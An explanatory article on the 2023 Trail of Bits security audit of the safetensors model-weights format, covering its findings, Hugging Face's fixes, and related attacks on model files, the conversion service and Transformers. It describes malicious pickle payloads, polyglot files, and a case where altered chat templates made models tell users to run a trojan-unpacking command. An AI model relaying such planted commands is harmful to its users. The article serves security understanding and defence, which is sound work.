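# Trail of Bits' 2023 Security Audit of the Safetensors Format

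## Pickle files, the safetensors format and the commissioning of the audit

Safetensors is a file format and small software library for storing the weights of machine-learning models. Hugging Face, the company behind the largest website for sharing such models, released it in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle, an older format whose files can run code on the computer that opens them. In March 2023 the New York security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the library for Hugging Face and two other developers of open models, EleutherAI and Stability AI. The auditors reported ten problems, nine of which Hugging Face had resolved by the time of their final report in May.

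The three organizations wanted the review because Hugging Face planned to make safetensors the default format in Transformers, its Python library for loading and running models. Hugging Face wanted outsiders to check first that the files were safe to open.

### What a weights file holds

A neural network consists of a program that defines a calculation and a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The weights are grouped into named arrays called tensors. The source code of the official safetensors reader and writer, *safetensors/tensor.rs* on docs.rs, includes a test file with the dimensions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The file has 160 tensors, the largest of which is a table of 50,257 by 768 numbers.

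People who publish a model upload its weights so that others can run it without training it themselves. Anyone can upload to the Hugging Face Hub, Hugging Face's model-sharing site, so its users routinely open files from strangers.

Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* explains that the usual PyTorch file and a safetensors file contain exactly the same data, the weights. These are a list of named arrays, which can be stored without any code. The danger came from the way PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, wrote the weights to disk.

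### How a pickle file runs code

PyTorch relied on pickle, Python's built-in tool for serialization, which means writing an object in memory to a file so that a program can rebuild it later. Pickle can store almost any Python object because the file it writes is in effect a small program, a list of instructions for rebuilding the object.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scanning pickle files for malicious content, describes how the program in a pickle file runs. An interpreter inside Python, the pickle virtual machine, carries out the instructions one by one and keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. Many instructions simply put a number or a string on the stack. An import instruction such as GLOBAL names a Python function, which the interpreter looks up and puts on the stack. A call instruction such as REDUCE takes a function and its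 arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back. At the final instruction, STOP, the interpreter returns the top item as the finished object.

Harmless files use this mechanism too. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of defenses against malicious pickle files, illustrates it with a toy library. When the library saves a tensor, it writes an instruction into the pickle file to call the library's own weight-reading function with a filename as the argument. But the file specifies which function to call, and ordinary pickle loading does not restrict the choice. An attacker can write a file that imports a function for running operating-system commands and calls it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs during loading, before the user's program receives any object it could inspect. Later instructions in the same file can still rebuild a working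 model, so the victim may notice nothing.

Security specialists had known for years that unpickling untrusted data was dangerous. Python's developers warned in the manual for version 3.1.4, "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source." Kellas and colleagues say the danger has been publicized since 2011. But the audit's three sponsors acknowledged in their joint announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, that the danger was not common knowledge in the wider machine-learning community.

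Two kinds of defense work without replacing pickle. A scanner searches a file for imports on a list of dangerous functions, but an attacker can get past it by using a function missing from the list or calling a listed one indirectly. A restricted loader permits only functions that its developers consider safe, so it also rejects harmless models that need other functions. PyTorch introduced a restricted loader in version 1.13, in November 2022, but made it the default only in version 2.6. At the time of the audit, a user who loaded a file without switching it on still ran any code the file contained.

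### The safetensors layout

Qin and colleagues class pickle as a "code-based" format and safetensors as a "data-based" one, meaning that a safetensors file can hold only data that fits a fixed scheme. Hugging Face's *safetensors*, the official description of the format, divides the file into three parts. The first 8 bytes hold the length of the header. The header comes next. It is written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the data section, which holds the tensors' raw bytes.

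Take a file with a single tensor, "w", a 2-by-2 grid of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its header reads:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

Each number takes 4 bytes, so all four take 16. The offsets are relative to the start of the data section, where "w" begins at byte 0 and ends just before byte 16. The numbers are stored row by row, so the first number of the second row is in bytes 8 to 11. The header is 57 bytes long, and the whole file is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes.

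That file is valid, but the official library would write a slightly longer one because it adds spaces to the end of the header until the header's length is a multiple of 8, so 57 becomes 64.

| Part of the file | Without padding | From the official writer |
|---|---|---|
| Length field | 8 bytes, holding the number 57 | 8 bytes, holding the number 64 |
| Header | 57 bytes | 57 bytes and 7 spaces |
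| Data section | 16 bytes, starting at byte 65 | 16 bytes, starting at byte 72 |
| Total | 81 bytes | 88 bytes |

The spaces are padding that makes the data section start at a multiple of 8 bytes, which helps programs that use the numbers in place. Padding is optional, and some files lack it. In *model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned causing performance issues*, the Hub user iankronquist reported a model whose header was 38,613 bytes long, so its weights began at an odd position, byte 38,621.

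The current safetensors code checks that these figures agree before it returns any tensor. For "w", four 32-bit numbers take up 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. The length field, header and data section must also add up to the exact size of the file, so the code rejects a file with even one extra byte at the end. The version that Trail of Bits examined did not make all of these checks.

This layout has no place for an instruction. The number type must come from a fixed list, which has 20 entries in the source code on docs.rs. The shape and the offsets are whole numbers. A tensor's name can be any text, and the header may include a block of notes, but the reader treats both as plain strings. Naming a tensor after a system command would not run the command, because the safetensors reader, unlike the pickle loader, does not look up a name from the file and call what it finds.

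A safetensors file cannot carry custom code, even when an honest developer would like it to, so the program that runs the model has to come from somewhere else. The format is designed so that loading a file does not execute code from it, but a programming mistake in the reader could in principle still let a malformed file do harm, which is why the format needed an audit. Hugging Face had reduced this risk, but not eliminated it, by writing the core of the library in Rust, a language that rules out many of the memory errors attackers exploit in older languages.

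### Speed, and the origin of the format

Safety alone might not have won users over, but the same layout also allows lazy loading, which means reading one tensor, or part of one, without reading the rest of the file. A program reads the first 8 bytes, then the header, and then jumps to the bytes it needs. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a short script that fetches the header of the GPT-2 file over the internet, which gives the name and shape of every tensor without downloading the weights.

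Lazy loading matters most for models too large for one graphics processor, where each processor needs only its share of the weights. Hugging Face reports that the format cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight graphics processors from 10 minutes to 45 seconds. The joint announcement also reports that loading on a CPU is around 100 times faster. Both figures come from the format's developers, and the second depends on the file already being in the computer's memory, where the library can use the bytes in place instead of copying them. Data must always be copied to a graphics processor, and for that case Hugging Face claims only that safetensors is at least as fast as PyTorch's format.

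In its description of safetensors, Hugging Face explains why it passed over existing formats. NumPy's format did not support bfloat16, a compact number type popular in machine learning. Protobuf, which the ONNX model format uses, limited files to 2 gigabytes. HDF5, a general scientific format, came closest, but its code ran to 210,000 lines, against about 400 for safetensors. Hugging Face calls its comparison of the formats a "very personal and probably biased view". A reviewer can read 400 lines closely in a few days, so the smaller codebase also made safetensors easier to audit.

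Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face wrote most of the library. According to ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, the code repository opened on 22 September 2022, and Patry made 243 of the 422 changes up to mid-2026. Version 0.0.1 came out the same day the repository opened, according to the release history in CERN's package index, and handled tensors from NumPy and PyTorch. Version 0.3.0 followed on 3 March 2023, less than three weeks before the auditors began.

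### How the audit came about

Sources differ on who commissioned the audit. The audit report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), and the firm's catalog entry, *SafeTensors* (Trail of Bits, 2023), both give EleutherAI as the client. The joint announcement says that Hugging Face "ordered" the audit, "in close collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI". Most likely, EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, signed the contract for a project the three had agreed on. The report names a contact at each: Stella Biderman at EleutherAI, Patry at Hugging Face and Garry Jean-Baptiste at Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. On that reading, Hugging Face, which developed the code, was not formally the auditors' client. But all three sponsors already used safetensors or planned to, and all hoped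 for a good result.

After a kickoff call on 15 March 2023, the auditors reviewed the code from 20 to 24 March and delivered a draft report on 27 March. Hugging Face then had about a month to make repairs before the auditors checked them in a fix review on 26 April. The final report is dated 3 May. Fredrik Dahlgren, Suha Hussain, Heidy Khlaaf and Evan Sultanik wrote the report, although they put the effort at two consultants and two person-weeks.

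They set out to answer four questions:

- Could an attacker use flaws in the library to run code remotely, or to make a program crash or hang?
- Does the library check its input well enough when it loads a file?
- Do the library's tests cover enough of the code, including its behavior on invalid or hostile files?
- Is the format specified clearly enough, or do gaps allow parser differentials (two programs reading the same file and getting different contents) and polyglot files (single files valid in two or more formats)?

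The last question also concerns code outside Hugging Face. Other programmers had already written their own safetensors readers, and a vague specification could lead two readers to interpret the same file differently even if each worked as intended.

The auditors had the source code and its documentation. They read the library and its Python interface by hand, ran automated tools that look for known weaknesses, and examined the existing tests. They also wrote property tests, which check a general rule against randomly generated inputs, in this case that tensors saved to a file and loaded again come back unchanged. The review covered one version of the repository, and Dahlgren and colleagues caution that a time-limited assessment cannot list every flaw.

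Each problem they did find, a "finding" in the report's terms, received a severity rating.

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | Could affect many users, with serious reputational, legal or financial consequences |
| Medium | Puts user information at risk; an attack could have reputational, legal or moderate financial consequences |
| Low | A small risk, or one the client has not marked as important |
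| Informational | No immediate risk, but relevant to good security practice |
| Undetermined | The auditors did not establish the extent of the risk |

A separate rating covers how hard a flaw is to exploit. "Low" difficulty means that attackers know the type of flaw well and can find or script tools to exploit it, so a low difficulty rating makes a finding more worrying, unlike a low severity rating. "Undetermined" severity means that a flaw could turn out to be trivial or grave. The auditors gave that rating to one of their ten findings, a flaw in the script that converts pickle files to safetensors.

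## What the auditors found in the file reader and how it was fixed

The other nine findings concern the library itself. Dahlgren and colleagues found that a malformed file could crash the program loading it, and that two programs could read different contents from the same file. They did not show, in any of the nine, a safetensors file that runs code when someone opens it.

### Method, tally and ratings

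The auditors ran nine automated tools, most of them for static analysis, which examines code without running it. Three led to findings: one searched for calls that can crash a Rust program (finding 6), one scanned the Python packages that safetensors depends on (finding 9), and one measured how much of the code the tests exercise (finding 5). Most of the other findings probably came from reading the code by hand, which is how the auditors looked for gaps in input checking.

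The auditors ran a round-trip test in Rust 100 times, saving and reloading random tensors each time. To make it pass, they had to assume things Hugging Face had not documented, for instance that no tensor dimension is ever zero. The test loaded only files that the library had just written, so it could not show how the library handles a file that an attacker built by hand.

The auditors reported ten findings, of which three were medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. None was high severity. Nine of the ten fall under "data validation", the auditors' category for code that relies too readily on the structure or values of its input.

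Dahlgren and colleagues also graded the code by category. They rated memory safety and error handling "Strong", the top grade, and testing and maintenance "Moderate". They rated arithmetic, data handling and documentation "Weak", which means there were many issues that affect safety.

The core library contains no "unsafe" Rust, code in which the compiler stops enforcing some of its memory rules. As a result, when a false number from a header slipped past the checks, it usually caused a panic rather than memory corruption. A panic is a controlled crash that occurs when a Rust program meets an error it does not handle.

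| Finding | Problem | Severity | Outcome at the fix review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check of tensor positions against the size of the data section | Medium | Resolved: the reader rejects leftover data |
| 2 | Tensor size calculations can overflow | Medium | Resolved: the reader checks for overflow |
| 3 | The library accepts zero-sized tensors | Informational | Not resolved: Hugging Face reverted its fix |
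| 4 | No check of requested slices against the tensor's shape | Low | Resolved: check added |
| 5 | Too few tests with hostile input | Medium | Resolved: more tests and input checks |
| 6 | Saving a file can cause a panic | Informational | Resolved: the library returns an error instead |
| 7 | Loosely specified JSON can lead to parser differentials | Low | Resolved: better documentation |
| 8 | The conversion script can run code hidden in a pickle file | Undetermined | Resolved: warning and confirmation message |
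| 9 | Most Python dependencies have no version requirement | Low | Resolved: version requirements added |
| 10 | No check for exceptional number values | Informational | Resolved: behavior documented |

### Data after the last tensor

The auditors singled out only one finding in their summary, TOB-SFTN-1. The version of the file reader they examined checked that each tensor began where the previous one ended and that its length matched its shape, but it did not check that the last tensor ended where the file did.

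The old reader accepted the 81-byte file with the single tensor "w" even after 100 arbitrary bytes were appended to it. It returned the same four numbers because the header was unchanged and "w" still occupied the first 16 bytes of the data section. If an attacker instead cut off the 16 bytes of data, the old reader still opened the remaining 65 bytes, and the program panicked only when it tried to read "w".

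The extra bytes are the more serious problem, because they allow polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format. Programs that open ZIP archives look for an index at the end of the file and tolerate unrelated data in front of it, so an attacker could append a ZIP archive to a safetensors file and both would remain valid. Keras, another library for building neural networks, uses a ZIP archive as its native format. An attacker could therefore publish one file that holds a harmless model for programs that read it as safetensors and a backdoored model for programs that recognize it as Keras, and testing the harmless model would not reveal the backdoor.

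The auditors built working polyglots that combined safetensors with Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a format from the TensorFlow library. The PDF of their report is also a valid ZIP archive that contains the four examples.

They described another route, through the first 8 bytes of the file. Many formats begin with a fixed signature that identifies them, while a safetensors file begins with the length of its header. An attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature and then pad the header with spaces to that length. The library caps the header at 100 million bytes, which rules out many signatures. For example, the "%PDF" that opens a PDF would mean a header of more than a billion bytes. But the four bytes that normally open a ZIP archive, followed by four zero bytes, give a length of 67,324,752 bytes, which is under the cap. Dahlgren and colleagues therefore advised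 Hugging Face to keep these signatures in mind if it ever changed the limit.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw with one check, which compares the combined size of the file's parts with its total size. In the altered example, the parts add up to 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes but the file has 181, so version 0.7.0 of *tensor.rs* rejects it. To catch the flaw if it returns, a test uses a file with the words "extra_bogus_data_for_polyglot_file" after the last tensor.

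An attack in November 2026 showed why that comparison is useful. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the Hugging Face Hub. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a format widely used to run language models on personal computers. Like safetensors, GGUF stores data rather than code. In the largest campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, the attacker uploaded two models with a Windows trojan after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so the models worked normally and no program gave a warning. One copy of the trojan was followed by about half a megabyte of filler, enough to hide it from a scanner that checks only the last few kilobytes. The other was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that scanners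 recognize.

The trojan did nothing until someone started it. On 26 November the attacker rewrote the models' chat templates, the small scripts that format a conversation as text for the model, so that every answer would begin with a command for the user to run. The command unpacked the trojan from the model file. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, but that is an upper limit on the number of "victims" in the title, since one person can download a file several times and many users would not have run the command.

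Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader rejects a file with anything after its declared tensors, which rules out this hiding place. The chat template trick also works with safetensors models, because they keep the same kind of template in a separate file.

The check on trailing data does not stop every polyglot file, although *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's current specification, says that requiring tensors to cover the whole data section "prevents the creation of polyglot files". The attacker also writes the header, and can declare the 100 appended bytes to be a tensor of 100 one-byte numbers. The sizes then add up, the reader accepts the file, and a ZIP archive in those bytes still opens as a ZIP archive. The extra tensor would at least appear in any listing of the file's contents. Malware can also be hidden inside genuine weights, as Düzgün points out, citing work from 2021 that wrote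 it into their least significant bits.

### Sizes that wrap around to zero

TOB-SFTN-2 concerns the multiplication that calculates a tensor's size in bytes from its shape. The reader stores whole numbers in 64 bits on an ordinary computer, so the largest it can hold is 2^64 − 1. A larger result wraps around, counting up again from 0. Rust does not check for this in release builds, the versions that users install.

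Suppose a header describes a tensor of 32-bit numbers with shape 2^32 by 2^32 but gives it an empty data range, 0 to 0.

1. The reader multiplies the dimensions: 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64, which wraps to 0.
2. It multiplies by 4 bytes per number: 0 × 4 = 0.
3. It compares the result with the data range, 0 − 0 = 0, and finds that they match.

The old reader would accept this header, which declares a tensor of 18 quintillion numbers and no data. The same overflow can occur when there is data. A shape of 4 by 2^60 + 1 needs 2^64 + 16 bytes, which wraps to 16, the length of "w". In the auditors' scenario, such a file loads normally but causes a panic later, when a program tries to read part of the tensor.

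The repaired reader uses Rust's checked multiplication, which reports an overflow instead of wrapping, and rejects any file that causes one. Its tests include one tensor shape that overflows when the reader counts the elements and another that overflows only when the reader converts that count to a size.

Hugging Face could fix only its own reader. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes the same mistake in a separate C++ reader, where a crafted 128-byte file passes every check, though the official reader rejects such a file. C++ does not stop a program from accessing memory past the end of a block, so the flaw can lead to a heap buffer overflow, a type of memory corruption that attackers can sometimes use to run code.

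The fix is also incomplete inside the official library. In version 0.7.0, the function a program calls to wrap its own bytes as a tensor, for instance before saving them, still multiplies the tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow. Opening a file does not call that function, so the gap affects only programs that pass it shapes from an untrusted source.

### One header, two sets of tensors

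TOB-SFTN-7 arises because the header is JSON, which pairs names with values, and a name can occur twice. The auditors cite a study of JSON parsers by the security firm Bishop Fox, which points out that the official JSON specification lets a parser keep the first value, keep the last or report an error.

JSON parsers handle duplicate names in three ways. Dahlgren and colleagues write that the official safetensors reader rejects a header with duplicate names because serde, the Rust library that parses it, rejects them. Python's built-in parser keeps the last value. As *duplicate names in json* explains, it collects the pairs in a list and then turns the list into a dictionary, where the later value replaces the earlier one. A popular Go parser, buger/jsonparser, keeps the first value. The difference already mattered in March 2023, because pysafetensors, an independent safetensors reader in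 Python, relied on parsers that accept duplicates without a warning.

A header could place tensor "a" at bytes 0 to 16 and tensor "b" at bytes 16 to 32, then list both again with the positions swapped. A reader that keeps the first values would load the two tensors the opposite way round from a reader that keeps the last. In both cases the tensors fill the data section exactly, so the check for trailing data would not catch the problem. An attacker could use this against an organization that inspects models with one reader and runs them with another. That is a fairly narrow set of circumstances, which fits the finding's low severity.

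The official reader may be less strict than the auditors believed. When serde fills a map (a table of names and values), it keeps the last value for a repeated name by default, according to *Module serde_with::rust::maps_first_key_wins*, the documentation of a serde add-on. Version 0.7.0 of the safetensors reader loads tensor names into such a map and doesn't check for duplicates itself, so it would probably accept the swapped header and load the same tensors as a Python reader.

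Hugging Face resolved the finding by adding a note to the specification: "Duplicate keys are disallowed. Not all parsers may respect this." The rule gives programmers a standard to follow and users a basis for bug reports, which the auditors had urged Hugging Face to file against tools that broke it. Some parsers may still accept duplicate keys, and a programmer who writes a new reader with Python's standard tools breaks the rule by default, without making any visible mistake. The auditors had also recommended publishing test files so that developers of different readers could check that they agreed on what was valid. A test file with a duplicate name would expose the problem immediately, but the specification does not point to such a collection.

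### The smaller findings

Finding 4 is that the old code did not check requests for a slice, or part, of a tensor against the tensor's shape. If a program asked for three columns from the first row of "w", which has only two columns, the third number it received would have been the first number of the second row. Larger requests could cause a panic. An attacker would need some influence over what the program requests, which helps explain the low rating.

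Hugging Face added the missing check, but slicing still produced other kinds of errors. According to the release notes quoted in *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), some requests for columns at regular intervals, such as every eighth column, had silently returned all the columns.

The tests behind finding 5 had high line coverage, averaging more than 87%, but very few of them fed the library invalid input, so its behavior on hostile files was largely untested. Hugging Face added tests in five rounds of changes. The suite in *tensor.rs* now includes tests for a truncated file, a header that is not valid text, and ten tensors all assigned the same 16 bytes. It also has a round-trip test very similar to the auditors', with 20 random cases instead of 100.

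Finding 6 concerned a call in the saving code that would panic if the header could not be converted to JSON. The auditors could not construct an input that triggered the panic, and Hugging Face replaced the call with ordinary error handling.

Finding 9 was that 11 of the 15 Python packages listed in the project's setup file had no version requirement, so an installer could install old releases with known flaws. Every release of PaddlePaddle, a machine-learning library, except the latest had a critical flaw that allowed arbitrary code execution. Hugging Face added all the missing version requirements.

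Finding 10 led only to a change in the documentation. A tensor may contain infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero), and either can spoil a model's later calculations. The specification now warns that the library does not check for these values. Checking would require reading every number in the file, and much of the format's speed comes from avoiding that.

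Finding 3 concerned zero-sized tensors, which have a dimension of 0 and therefore contain no data. The auditors recommended rejecting them, along with tensors that have no dimensions at all. Hugging Face did so, then discovered that PyTorch and other libraries produce models with zero-sized tensors, and that the new version could no longer load these models. It reverted the change, and the auditors marked the fix "Impracticable". That left nine of the ten findings resolved, two of them (7 and 10) by documentation alone. The reversal seems to matter little in practice, because the overflow check already rejects the 2^32 by 2^32 example that a ban on empty tensors would also have blocked.

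### A signature, a version number and an end to JSON

The auditors attributed several of their findings to the format's incomplete specification. They listed four questions that it left open. The specification now answers all four, but only the answer to the last one made the file reader stricter.

| Question from the audit | Current answer |
|---|---|
| Which subset of JSON may the header use? | Whatever serde's JSON parser accepts, with duplicate names disallowed |
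| May a tensor have zero length? | Yes |
| May tensors contain NaN or infinity? | Yes |
| Must every byte of the data section belong to a tensor? | Yes |

The auditors had criticized the format's reliance on serde, warning that a change in serde's behavior would change the meaning of safetensors files. Hugging Face has kept a similar arrangement. It still leaves the details of JSON to the parser and reserves the right to alter "anything obscure" for safety reasons.

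The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but in version 0.7.0 the official reader's check for this is disabled, with a comment saying to add it in version 0.4.0. Version 0.8.0, released in 2026, explicitly allows spaces before the brace. A third-party reader that follows the specification could therefore reject a file that the official reader accepts, which is the kind of parser differential the audit warned about.

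Dahlgren and colleagues also proposed three changes to the layout itself:

- a signature at the start of the file, to identify it and make polyglots harder to build
- a version number, so that the format could change over time
- in the long term, a custom binary header in place of JSON, described in a language such as Kaitai Struct, from which software can generate matching readers for many programming languages

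The auditors wanted the signature and the version number added before the format spread further. Hugging Face has adopted none of the three changes. A safetensors file still starts with the length of its header. In its April 2026 announcement, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, Hugging Face describes a JSON header and promises users that the format will stay the same.

Compatibility is the obvious reason not to add a signature to the format. Existing readers would interpret the signature as a header length and reject the file, so the change became harder each year as the format spread. Hugging Face calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary", but defends it by saying that people can read it and that parsing it takes very little time compared with loading the weights.

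Because the format has no version number, an older reader can't tell when a file needs a newer library. Version 0.8.0 of the library, for example, added new number types for AMD hardware, and an older reader that encounters one can report only an invalid header. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* says that "all self-respecting file formats need versioning" and proposes a variant called "tensorsafe", which starts with a signature and a version number and moves the header to the end of the file.

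## Code execution outside the weights file: the conversion script and model configuration

TOB-SFTN-8 is the only one of the ten findings in which a model file could run code through Hugging Face's own software. It concerns convert.py, the script in the safetensors repository that converts PyTorch pickle files to safetensors files.

The script must load a pickle file to convert it, and loading the file runs any code hidden in it. PyTorch's restricted loader, enabled with `weights_only=True`, would have blocked most such code, but the script did not use it. An attacker could therefore take control of the computer doing the conversion, even though the new safetensors file would be harmless. Dahlgren and colleagues noted that the script's documentation correctly told users that nobody could put arbitrary code into the new file, but did not warn them about the pickle file.

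### The warning and the hosted service

In the auditors' scenario, an attacker uploads a malicious PyTorch model to the Hugging Face Hub. If Hugging Face runs the conversion script on its own servers, converting the model runs the attacker's code there. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face had deployed the script on the Hub or, if it had, what protections were in place, so they left the severity undetermined. They rated the difficulty of an attack as low.

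For the short term, Trail of Bits advised Hugging Face to warn users against running the conversion script on untrusted files. For the long term, it recommended enabling restricted loading if possible, or removing the script if not. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding resolved.

An early copy of the script on Hugging Face has the new prompt but still loads files without restriction. The prompt describes unpickling as "inherently unsafe" and asks whether to continue. Pressing Enter counts as yes, and adding `-y` to the command skips the question. *Free Hugs*, a series by the security company Checkmarx on risks in Hugging Face's software, points out that an attacker could add `-y` to the instructions published with a model, which many users copy without reading closely.

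The prompt also advised anyone who did not trust a file to use a hosted service, and suggested Hugging Face's own conversion service first. According to Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors*, that service ran the same convert.py. The service never showed the prompt, because people used it through a web page and the prompt appeared only when someone started the script from a command line.

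Hugging Face deliberately sent people to the service. Its *Diffusers documentation*, written for its image-generation library, told users that a bad file would cause trouble for the Hub and not for their own computers, adding, "And we're equipped with dealing with it." The service ran in a Space, a type of isolated container in which any user of the site can run programs on Hugging Face's servers. Isolation was not enough protection, because this container held the credentials of an official Hugging Face account and produced model files for other people to load.

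### HiddenLayer's test of the conversion service

*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024), by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI models, showed that the auditors' scenario worked on the live service.

Anyone could enter the name of a public model repository on the service's web page, without the owner's permission. The service downloaded the model, converted it and used the official SFconvertbot account to open a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

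The researchers built a PyTorch model that ran their code when loaded. They tried it first on a local copy of the converter and then on the live service, which converted the model and opened a pull request as usual. In another test, their code made the live service contact a web server they controlled, so an attacker could also have sent data out of the container.

As safeguards, the script compared the sizes of the old and new files and checked that their tensors matched. But both checks ran after the pickle file had loaded, in the same program as any hostile code, so that code could interfere with them. The researchers bypassed the size check this way.

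The service used an access token, a kind of password, to open pull requests as SFconvertbot. Code running in the container could access the token, and an attacker could have used it to send pull requests to any repository on the site under the bot's name. The researchers did not take the token.

They also tested whether an attacker could make the service tamper with other people's models. They ran the test in their own Space, which imitated the service, and their changes survived a page refresh.

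| Step in a possible attack | Where HiddenLayer tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run code by submitting a model | Local copy and live service | Worked |
| Contact an outside server | Live service | Worked |
| Take the bot's token | Nowhere | Token within reach, but not taken |
| Send malicious pull requests to other people's repositories | Nowhere | Possible with the token |
| Alter the service for later users | HiddenLayer's own test Space | Worked there |

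HiddenLayer's summary slightly overstates what these tests showed by presenting the malicious pull requests and the takeover of later conversions as demonstrated. Both were likely to work, but Hugging Face may have had protections outside the container, such as monitoring or regular restarts, that the tests would not have revealed. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) understates the tests by reporting that the researchers used a local copy "rather" than the live service.

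HiddenLayer reported no known compromise, but it asked whether someone had attacked the service earlier. Attackers were active on the Hub at the time. Security Boulevard also describes a scan by the security firm JFrog that found about 100 malicious models there, roughly 95% of them in PyTorch format. Converting one of these PyTorch models with the unrestricted script could have run its code inside the service.

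A malicious pull request would have needed the owner's approval to change a repository, but owners tended to trust the bot, and Google and Microsoft had both accepted changes from it. Some uses of a converted file needed no approval. According to the bot's standard message, the demonstration on a model's page would use the new file even if the owner never accepted it. SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* records that Hugging Face also changed Transformers: if a user asked for safetensors weights that a repository lacked, the library would look for an unaccepted conversion. If there was none, Transformers would request one from the service and load it.

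### Hugging Face's response

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. Security Boulevard's article includes no reply from Hugging Face, but by March 2026 the service's code loaded pickle files with `weights_only=True`, the setting the auditors had recommended three years earlier. A user's copy of the service on Hugging Face already had the setting in June 2024. Unless that user added it, Hugging Face made the change within about four months of HiddenLayer's report.

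The copy of the script in the safetensors repository seems to have changed later. Checkmarx, writing some time after August 2024, found that it still called PyTorch's ordinary loader, and used it to run a harmless command hidden in a model.

A script like that is now safer on recent versions of PyTorch, because of the restricted default that PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced.

### Was the finding resolved?

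"Partly resolved" would have been more accurate than "resolved", which was fair only if it meant that Hugging Face had followed the auditors' short-term advice. The fix went slightly further than that advice, which asked only for a warning in the documentation, but it did not address the attack described in the finding, which targeted the Hub. It left the unsafe loading in place and encouraged people with suspicious files to send them to the service.

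The auditors understandably missed this because their assignment covered the safetensors library, not the hosted service. But the service was probably already running during the audit, since the file history on Hugging Face dates its first files to around late 2022. If the prompt they examined in April 2023 matched the early copy, it included the service's web address, which was enough to answer their question about deployment. They still left the severity undetermined in the final report.

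In the sponsors' joint announcement, the first important result EleutherAI listed was that "No critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution was found." This matches the audit's findings on the code that reads safetensors files, but it is misleading as a summary of all ten findings, because the title of finding 8 describes the conversion utility as "vulnerable to arbitrary code execution". The statement is technically correct only because it is limited to "critical" flaws, and the auditors had not determined how severe this one was. The announcement's list of important findings omits the conversion script, so someone who read only the announcement would not have learned that converting an untrusted model was dangerous.

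### Code execution through a configuration file

A model repository usually contains more than weights. The `config.json` file specifies the type and size of network that Transformers should build. Other files are used to prepare text for the model, and some repositories include Python code for unusual designs. Transformers is supposed to run this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The setting is off by default, and many organizations forbid their staff to turn it on.

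Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let a configuration file bypass this protection. Transformers copied almost every entry in config.json into its own settings, including entries meant only for internal use. One internal setting selected the code for attention, a central calculation in language models, and could point to a package on the Hub. Transformers would download and import that package without checking whether the user had allowed remote code, and importing a Python package runs its code.

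An attacker could therefore publish a model with valid safetensors weights and one malicious line in its configuration. The attacker's code would run without warning when a victim loaded the model in the ordinary way, and the model could still work normally afterwards.

The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers with the optional kernels package, which supplies faster code for graphics processors. Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks around the period of exposure, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The smaller number is a much better guide to how many installations were at risk, and even that is probably too high, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto argues that the requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", since companies with valuable data and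 credentials are more likely to install kernels, but it surely did both. Pluto does not report any real attack that used the flaw.

Pluto reported the problem on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. Transformers now ignores the dangerous entry, along with a similar one, when it reads a configuration file. It also refuses to load kernels from outside Hugging Face's own collection unless the user has allowed remote code. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted entries to a list of forbidden ones, which protects only against anticipated dangers.

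Users learned of the danger much later. The release notes for version 5.3.0 listed "a security vulnerability" among routine fixes but did not explain that it could let an attacker run code. The flaw did not appear in the US government's public vulnerability database until 24 May, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered it on 4 June. By Pluto's count, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads nearly three months after the fix. Pluto had proposed a severity rating of 9.6 out of 10, or "critical", but Hugging Face rated the flaw 7.8, or "high".

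Pluto compares the flaw with CVE-2025-32434, an earlier PyTorch flaw disclosed in April 2025, which let a crafted model file run code even when the user had switched on restricted loading. The conversion service had come to rely on that same protection. The auditors' long-term advice would have made the service much safer, but not completely safe. Pluto recommends that organizations load models in isolated containers with no access to credentials or the internet. The conversion service had to download models and open pull requests, so it could not follow all of that advice, but it could have loaded pickle files in one container and kept the bot's token in another.

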